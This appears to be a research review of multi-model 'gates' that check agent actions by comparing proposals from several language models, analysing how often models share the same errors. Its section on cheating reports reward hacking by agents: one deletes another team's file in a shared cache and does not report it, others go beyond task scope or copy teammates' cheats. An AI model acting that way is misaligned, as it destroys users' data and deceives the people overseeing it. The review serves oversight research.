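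Models also tend to make the same choices in areas the instructions don't mention. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examines automation scripts that three models wrote from identical prompts. Every script that watched a folder could let an attacker reach files outside it, and every script that sent email let an attacker insert code into the message template. Such scripts can all work correctly on ordinary inputs, so comparing their outputs on those inputs would not reveal the flaws.

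Checking a program against a formal specification written by a model doesn't necessarily catch mistakes. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which the specification used the same mistaken method as the program, so the program passed the check.

### From programs to actions

All 419 shared failures in the launch experiment came from one choice of circle, which 18 AI programmers made separately. Proposing an action is more like making that choice than like running the finished program, because an agent makes a new decision at each step, while a program repeats one decision many times. For a gate, the 14% chance that two randomly chosen programs both used the wrong circle may therefore be more relevant than the 57 joint failures in a million inputs. However, the 14% applies to the worst step in the specification, and most of the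 other steps caused no shared failures.

The experiments also removed many bad programs before counting joint failures. An agent's command is not screened this way unless the gate first runs it on a copy of the system. Without screening, more of the models' mistakes would remain, though crude mistakes may be less likely to match across models.

Nogueira and colleagues excluded the six contest problems that allowed more than one correct output. An agent often has several good actions to choose from, so false alarms will be far more common for actions than for these programs.

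Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independent failures, because the instructions are precise and each problem stands alone. They argue that models that fail together on these problems are unlikely to fail independently in messier work. This is persuasive for mistakes caused by unclear instructions, such as misreading `/backups/active/`. But there are also more ways to be wrong in messier work, so two mistaken agents may be less likely to propose the same harmful command.

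## Whether models from different labs make the same mistakes

The wrong circle shows that models in different companies' coding tools can make the same mistake on one specification. Multiple-choice exams provide broader evidence, because software can check thousands of answers against a key and detect when two models chose the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they measured how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong. That share is the *s* in the formula for a gate's miss rate.

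| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Wrong options per question | 3 | Usually 9 |
| Matches expected if models pick wrong options at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Matches observed, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Pairs that match more often than chance | 97.5% | 100% |

The chance figures assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. Exam writers try to make some wrong options more plausible than others, so a high match rate doesn't prove that the models reason alike. A gate that compared these answers would still let through 60% of the cases on HELM where both models were wrong.

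Using models from different companies lowered the match rate only a little. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. An average pair that shared neither had a fitted match rate of about 40%, three times the chance level. On HELM, sharing a company added 2.2 points.

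Accuracy made more difference on HELM than on Hugging Face. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both missed. For two models one standard deviation above the average, the figure was about 74%. The same increase in accuracy added about 5 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models fail together on fewer questions, so a higher *s* doesn't mean that more errors get through in total. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the rise, since two good models will often agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong.

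Some pairs of models from different labs share too many mistakes to be useful as a panel. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, so a customer choosing by company name would have assumed they were independent.

### Similarity and capability

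Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness over all questions, including those that one or both models got right. Their measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They then average over all questions. Chance agreement is

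p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · m,

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and m is the average of 1 divided by the number of wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and are always certain of their answers. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.42.

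Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. On both tests, the more accurate models were more alike. The trend also held within individual subjects.

CAPA doesn't show how many errors a gate would miss. The two models in the example could both be right on the same 80% of questions and give different wrong answers to the rest, and a gate would then miss no errors. Or they could both be right on 70%, give the same wrong answer on 10%, and disagree on the remaining 20%, where exactly one is right. A gate would then miss the errors on 10% of questions. CAPA is 0.42 in both cases. The rising trend is worrying mainly because Kim and colleagues, who counted only matching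 wrong answers, also found one.

Similarity between models also affects panels that review a shared proposal. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-form answers from 39 models without seeing the answer key. The grading models gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

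### Forecasts

Forecasting is closer to an agent's work than an exam is, because the model has to judge an uncertain situation without a list of options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, averaging 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

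The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro excluded the questions on which all three were right and extremely confident. The average correlation on the other 414 questions was 0.78.

This number exaggerates how much the models share, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without having any opinion in common. An event that surprises everyone also pushes every forecaster's error the same way, however independently they work. The same problem affects the results from Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs. For each pair of models, they subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings and found that the resulting errors had correlations of around 0.65.

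All three forecasters leaned towards yes, which is a better sign of a common bias. On average, Claude overstated the chance of a yes by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. These models are now old, and newer ones may lean differently.

### How much is just difficulty

Judging whether two models are too alike requires a baseline for how alike independent models would be. Kim and colleagues assumed that independent models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, and Goel and colleagues adjusted for each model's overall accuracy. Neither baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others.

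Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty and found that much of the apparent likeness disappeared. Nikhil Garg had also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and the new analysis covers the same two leaderboards, with more models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

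Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these numbers to the leaderboard data, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones, and measured how strongly the differences were correlated between models. The correlations were high when the fit gave every item the same difficulty. They shrank sharply when difficulty could vary, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

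The result also depends on which models are in the analysis. When Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, the leftover correlations fell to the level of noise, although those models probably share much of their training data and design. If every model in the sample misses the same questions, the method treats those questions as hard. As Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared.

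They also prove that question difficulty alone can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers, if difficulty is defined flexibly enough. With two models, the questions can be sorted into four types: both models right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. Within each type, both results are certain, so knowing one adds nothing about the other and the models count as independent. With m models, 2ᵐ types are always enough.

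Goel and colleagues had also tested difficulty and reached a different conclusion. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that models were about equally similar at every level, and slightly more so on the hardest questions. Both results can be right, because Jo and colleagues treat every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a difficult item. Grouping whole questions by difficulty doesn't remove the effect of such options from the comparison.

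Jo and colleagues say the HELM data can't show whether the models are independent or whether the whole sample is too uniform to reveal what they share. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that didn't match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, but fitted better with developer and model family. The researchers accept this as evidence of some real common structure.

### Why a gate misses the error either way

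A gate that blocks actions when models disagree will let through a wrong answer they share, whether they share it because of common training or because, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some cases are harder than others. Kim and colleagues' raw counts therefore still stand despite Jo and colleagues' criticism.

Correcting for difficulty can hide the errors that matter most for a gate. If nearly every model took `/backups/active/` to mean backups in progress, an analysis using item response theory would treat the name as a hard item and find no unusual similarity between the models. But those models would all still propose deleting the restore points. Uncorrected counts of matching wrong actions are therefore better for predicting what the gate will miss.

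The best remedy depends on why the models share a mistake. If they share it because one derives from the other, replacing one of them with a model from another family should help. If the directory name misleads nearly every model, a third lab's model will probably misread it too. Showing the panel the README would help more, as would delaying every deletion long enough to reverse it. A person who knows the system may also find the case easy, because "hard" here only means hard for the models in the sample.

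Because tasks vary in difficulty, the correlation between two models' errors on one set of tasks is also a poor guide to their correlation on another. For example, the same two models will fail together more often on a server full of ambiguous names than on a well-documented one.

### Predicting which models will fail together

An operator choosing a panel would want to know which models share the fewest wrong answers before running them on thousands of labelled cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the models' ordinary writing predicts which of them share wrong answers. They compared 38 models (703 pairs) on ten families of benchmarks, with five attempts at each question.

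Their outcome measure is close to what is needed to evaluate a gate. They pair each attempt by one model with each attempt by the other, keep the pairings in which at least one answer is wrong, and count how often both give the same wrong answer. Of the pairings they keep, a gate that compared answers would let through only those with the same wrong answer. Across four example model pairs on GPQA, this share ranges from 2.1% to 46.5%. Part of that range reflects accuracy, since weak models have more errors to share.

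To correct for chance, Tieman and Markou then estimated how often the two models' wrong answers would match, given each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched one another. The corrected score is how far the observed match rate exceeds that estimate, scaled to a maximum of 1, as in CAPA.

To predict this score, they collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, none of them from the benchmarks, and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' replies together. If two texts x and y have patterns in common, the program needs little extra space for the second once it has read the first. With C for compressed size, the distance is

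(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

This distance partly reflects which characters a model uses most. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every reply, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones didn't predict. What remains depends on the order of the characters in a model's replies.

Pairs of models that were further apart on this adjusted distance tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in what their replies meant. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the intervals for six of the individual benchmarks included zero.

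Difference in meaning did not identify models that make different mistakes. With accuracy controlled, its correlation with shared wrong answers was −0.019, indistinguishable from zero. When Tieman and Markou also held the compression distance fixed, the correlation became 0.160, so models that differed more in meaning tended to share more wrong answers. Two models that say different things in conversation may therefore still choose the same wrong answer. The compression distance without the shuffling adjustment was also positively correlated with shared wrong answers, at 0.101.

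A rank correlation of −0.216 is weak. Squared, it means that distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank after adjusting for the controls. The averages look more useful, since the corrected score was 0.167 among the closest pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the most distant fifth. But even the distant pairs shared more wrong answers than the chance estimate, and Tieman and Markou didn't build a panel to test whether choosing distant models would improve it.

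The chance correction also makes the result less informative for a gate, because it removes the wrong answers that attract models in general, and a gate misses those too. The method could help an operator shorten a long list of candidate models, because it needs no answer key. For the final choice, counting matching wrong actions on a few hundred cases from the agent's own work would be more informative.

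### Why the models are alike

Spiro suggests three reasons for the similarity: overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback, and the transformer design that nearly all these models use. The forecasting study tested none of them, but other work gives some evidence on each.

Every large lab trains on much of the public internet. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically how a common dataset can make several accurate models fail together. Suppose one case in 1,000 belongs to a rare group that needs a different answer. A random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none of that group. If so, nothing in the data distinguishes the group, and every model trained on the sample may get those cases wrong. Cutting the chance of missing the group to 1% takes about 4,600 examples.

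Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by gaps in the training data from errors caused by randomness in training. Retraining from a new random start can correct the random errors, but it can't supply examples that the data lack. Their proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers trained on one dataset, whereas different labs' datasets overlap without being identical. Still, if hardly any public text describes a system where a folder named "active" holds the only restore points, models from every lab will have had little chance to learn that such systems exist.

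Some of the shared errors may come from the people who wrote the training data. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of Metaculus forecasters. The correlation was 0.87 for questions settled before ChatGPT's release but −0.28 for those settled after it, and five subject areas provide only slim evidence. If models do inherit human biases, a person who reviews an escalated action may make the same mistake as the panel.

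Goel and colleagues have the best evidence on training methods. They compared two types of Falcon3 model, a transformer and an alternative design called Mamba, with transformers of similar accuracy from other labs. Each model had a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions.

| CAPA between | Base versions | Instruction-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
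| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The instruction-trained versions were more alike in every row. The Falcon transformer's similarity to the other labs' transformers rose at least fourfold, making it more similar to them than to Falcon's own Mamba model. Across the larger set of models, similarity also rose faster with accuracy among instruction-trained models than among base models. Goel and colleagues think this may be because labs use similar instruction data. The Mamba model was less like the other labs' models than the Falcon transformer was, so a different design may reduce the similarity a little, but this comparison covers only a few small models.

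A lab can also train its model on the outputs of another lab's model (distillation). The new model may then learn the other model's mistakes along with its skills. Another experiment by Goel and colleagues gives an idea of how strong this effect can be, although they designed it to study something else. They trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers that smaller models gave in 15 two-choice tasks. In nine of the 12 pairings, the two models came from different labs.

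For comparison, they also trained each larger model on correct answers. On test questions that both this version and the small teacher got right, the student that learned from the teacher was wrong about 3% of the time. On questions that the comparison version got right but the teacher got wrong, the student was wrong 28% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, every one of those errors matched the teacher's. Some of the gap is noise, since training on a different random half of the data changed about 11% of answers. The questions the teacher got wrong were probably also harder. Even so, students seem to pick up errors they would otherwise have avoided. They did not repeat most of the teacher's errors, so distillation makes two models more alike but not identical.

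Distillation is a particular problem for gates because a model's brand doesn't reveal it. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, but this doesn't exclude a model that one company trained on another's outputs. For the same reason, an operator can't rely on choosing models from different developers. A pair whose errors matched as often as those of text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 would be unsuitable for a gate, whatever the explanation.

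### Cheating in agent tasks

Exam answers are very different from tool calls, and the closest large set of measurements on agents concerns cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent meets the literal terms of a task in a way its user wouldn't accept. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario much like the one with the backup volume, in which an agent had to free space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

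Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models, but models from the same company could differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

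Such a spread doesn't show that the models would check one another well, because the rates don't measure how often two models cheat in the same scenario. Suppose two models each have a published cheating rate of 8%. If both always cheat in the same two scenarios out of 25 and never in the others, they cheat together in 8% of runs. If each cheats only in two scenarios where the other doesn't, they never cheat together.

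Two models' error rates only set limits on how often both get the same case wrong. That overlap can't exceed the lower rate, and if the rates add up to more than 100%, it is at least the excess.

| Pair, with cheating rates | Least possible overlap | Overlap if independent | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 0% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
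| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 13.7% | 32.0% | 50.9% |

The first row is reassuring only because GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever cheats in these scenarios. A gate that included it would let through very few cheats however the models' failures overlapped, though an operator with access to such a model might do better to use it as the agent. In the second row, Hydrogen might share all of Neon's cheats or none of them, and the gate's value depends on how many they share. They might also cheat in different ways, which a gate that compares actions would catch.

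Similar error rates also don't show whether models make the same mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, counting any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese press report on the results, all five models tested from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Common methods included searching the internet for ready-made solutions and attacking systems that weren't the target, but the mix varied between models. The models could have these rates whether they cheated on the same tasks or on entirely different ones. The true rates may also be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases.

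Counting how often two models cheat on the same tasks requires results for each task. Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, which can show whether two models tend to cheat in the same environments. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides more detailed data. It includes command-line tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, so that software can reliably detect each cheat, and its release contains the full record of every agent's actions. A researcher could use those records to count the tasks on which two models both cheat and check whether they do it the same way.

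Such counts would still describe models working alone, but a gate's panel often sees what the agent has already done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

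Vaid's agents were solving tasks as a team, so a panel that only checks actions may behave differently. But if the effect carries over, models that rarely cheat in the same scenarios when tested separately could start to cheat together once the history they all read contains one cheat. A blocked proposal could still have this effect if it stayed in that history, so the gate's software should remove it before asking the panel about the next step.

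## How well disagreement detects errors

A gate misses the mistakes its models share, but it can still be useful if most other mistakes make the models disagree. Machine learning researchers have looked for errors this way for more than thirty years. In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee, a method for choosing which examples a person should label. Several learners train on the same labelled examples, and the method selects new examples on which they disagree most. In the simple problems the researchers analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of labels, much faster than with randomly chosen examples.

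Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, estimate the uncertainty of a prediction from how much several copies of a neural network disagree. The copies are trained from different random starting points, and they tend to disagree more on kinds of input that the training data didn't contain.

In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Yiding Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that disagreement could estimate an error rate without labels. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data but with different random seeds. The share of new inputs on which two networks disagreed was close to each network's error rate on those inputs.

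The rate at which two such networks disagree equals their average error rate if the networks are calibrated as a group, meaning that an answer 70% of them choose is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other share. Suppose that a share qₖ of all such networks would choose answer k on some input. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 1 − Σqₖ². If the networks are calibrated, a random network is right with probability Σqₖ·qₖ, so its error rate is also 1 − Σqₖ². Calibration also requires unanimous answers to always be right. The nine language models in Kohli's experiment were far from calibrated, since 9.1% of their unanimous answers were wrong.

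### Running one agent several times

The simplest panel is one model run repeatedly. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested how well this works for agents. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question required combining facts from two documents, and the agent could search for titles, open a document or finish with an answer.

The average number of different action sequences across the ten runs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Agents answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when they followed at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes. For Claude, the link between variation and accuracy disappeared once Mehta adjusted for difficulty. A gate can still use variation as a signal, since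 it should block actions on hard questions.

Variation between runs detected wrong answers with an AUROC ranging from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Mehta reports whichever measure of variation worked best for each model. At the threshold chosen for Claude, 64% of wrong answers triggered an alarm, but 76% of alarms were for right answers. On a subset of the questions, the models' stated confidence did worse, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for variation between runs.

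Mehta also compared voting with answering only when three runs agreed. The last column below, calculated from the other figures, shows the share of a single run's errors that the unanimity rule would let through.

| Model | One run right | Majority of three right | Right when all three agree | Questions answered when all three must agree | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 26% |
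| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 62% |

Voting added at most 2 points, while requiring unanimity added 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. Voting helps little because it raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. Suppose an agent is right in 60% of runs on one question and in 40% on another. A majority of three is right 65% of the time on the first and 35% on the second, so the average stays at 50%. A rule that requires all three runs to agree only has to detect that the runs differ, not find the right answer. Across the two questions, it lets a wrong answer through at most 14% of the time, although it stops 72% of cases.

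Neither rule helps when every run makes the same mistake. Mehta attributes this to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a path ending in the same wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 10% of questions had a wrong majority answer and at most two action sequences. Such questions made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which helps explain why unanimity let more of Claude's errors through. On the hardest questions, however, about 30% of these apparent errors were right answers marked wrong because they took a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

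Gemini's result shows that how well disagreement detects errors depends on what is compared. The number of different action sequences was a good predictor of its errors, but its three answers often agreed when they were wrong. It seems to have reached the same wrong answers through different actions.

A stricter rule catches more errors but leaves more questions unanswered. When GPT-5 had to give the same answer five times, it answered only 48% of the questions and got 90.2% of those right.

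These rules all compare finished answers, while a gate has to judge an action before it runs. Mehta found that agreement on the agent's second action barely predicted whether its final answer would be right, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.60. Early differences may not matter, since two runs can search for different words and still open the same document. The finding is consistent with comparing proposals only at irreversible steps, but Mehta's agents could only search, read and answer, so it doesn't show how well comparison works at those steps.

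### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that repeated runs can't expose. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. It then tests semantic entropy, a method that groups a model's answers by meaning and measures their spread across the groups. The method's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on ordinary errors by four models, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is roughly guessing. This is almost inevitable given the definition, because the spread is zero when all the answers match, and no correct answer can score lower than that.

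Tan and colleagues tested Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made fewer ordinary errors, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across runs, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Comparing repeated runs may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Newer models can also be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company reports. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, with three variants of each kind, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same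 wrong answer to every variant.

Discarding the 10% of answers with consistency scores below 0.8 still cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. A higher threshold would have helped little, because most of the remaining wrong answers were almost perfectly consistent.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that agreement was an even weaker sign of correctness on GPQA. Its 53 participants, from a graduate computer science course, collected 50 answers per question from three OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for every participant who asked them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

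Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. In a follow-up with 48 questions, shuffling the options cut GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and its most frequent answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the order of any listed options should vary between runs, so that a preference for one position isn't mistaken for agreement.

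### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Most agents now use models that reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects repeated errors by comparing each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning switched on and off. Switching doesn't change a model's weights, so differences in size or training could not affect the comparison.

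For each problem, Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If four of six wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, C is (12 + 2)/30, or about 0.47. This is the *s* from the formula for a gate's miss rate, applied to repeated runs of one model.

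With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the model made several errors, so the averages with and without reasoning covered different problems. When Althoubi kept only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, C still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

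Reasoning raised C, but it also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. With a higher C, a gate that compared repeated runs would catch a smaller share of the errors, but there would be far fewer errors to catch, so more errors would not necessarily get through.

Reasoning can also make a model's own confidence misleading. In the smaller model, a high probability for the answer's words was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when it was on. Althoubi suggests that with reasoning on, the probability mostly reflects how firmly the reasoning has already settled on an answer. An operator therefore can't assume that a confidence threshold set in one mode works in the other.

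### What a second model can add

Multiple-choice tests limit how well any signal from a model's own output can detect its errors. If a model guesses, a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Althoubi works out the highest possible AUROC. Suppose a model has accuracy a on questions where a random guess succeeds with probability c, and it either knows the answer or guesses at random. It knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions, and the best possible AUROC is

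K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

The first term counts the right answers the model knew, which a perfect signal would rank above every error. The second counts lucky guesses, which rank above an error only half the time. Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA with four options, so the limit on its AUROC was about 0.73. Its actual AUROC of 0.61 is much closer to that limit than to a perfect score of 1.

A second model doesn't have this limit. If it answers correctly, it will agree with the first model's correct guesses and disagree with the wrong ones.

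Gorbett and Jana's score for how improbable an answer looks to a second model is called cross-model perplexity. The second model only reads the question and the answer, and software records the probability it gave to each token, a word or part of a word. The formula is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the question, yₜ is token t of the answer, T is the number of tokens and p is the second model's probability. If it gave every token a probability of 0.5, CMP is 2. If it gave every token a probability of 0.01, CMP is 100. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability.

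Across 15 pairs of small models on MMLU, CMP had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. CMP scored higher in 12 of the pairs. The largest difference came from two models of the same size. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty detected its errors no better than chance (0.50), while Qwen2.5-7B's surprise detected them with an AUROC of 0.90.

Gorbett and Jana's comparison of CMP with other checks is more useful for a gate. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the first. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

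| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA without one | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise (CMP) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers separately, and software compares | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model judges whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Spread of ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

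Comparing separate answers beat CMP on all four tests. It takes more compute because the second model has to write an answer, but a gate that collects separate proposals does this anyway. For a check with only two outcomes, AUROC is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of right answers it passes, so a score of 0.76 could mean that it flags 80% of errors and passes 72% of right answers. The 0.90 on GSM8K is due in large part to the second models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% of those problems right, so comparing an answer with its answer was almost the same as comparing it with the correct one.

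Asking the second model to judge the first model's answer worked little better than guessing. This is further evidence for having both models propose answers separately instead of having one review the other's, although larger models are probably much better judges than these.

CMP has two weaknesses that matter for commands. It averages over the whole answer, so one wrong word in a long answer hardly changes the score. If nine tokens have a probability close to 1 and the tenth has a probability of 0.01, CMP is only about 1.6. A deletion command that is correct except for the directory name would therefore look almost normal. CMP can also penalize a correct answer because the second model would have worded it differently. For example, two shell commands can delete the same files but differ in text.

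The method also fails when both models lack the same knowledge. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were almost equally accurate on TriviaQA with a source text. In that test, CMP detected Mistral's errors with an AUROC of only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. CMP worked better on TriviaQA when the second model was much more accurate than the first, but the difference in accuracy had no clear effect on MMLU. Gorbett and Jana did not test any second model that was less accurate than the first.

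Tan and colleagues used a second model to detect self-consistent errors. They trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer, and combined this with a similar classifier for the first model. On science questions, adding Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88. The method needs labelled examples. It also needs access to both models' internals, which commercial developers don't normally provide.

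### Panels from one family or several

Liu measured how strongly errors correlated in three kinds of panel: repeated runs of one model, three Qwen models of different sizes, and four models from different developers.

| Test | One model repeated | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| MATH-500 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
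| AIME 2025 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

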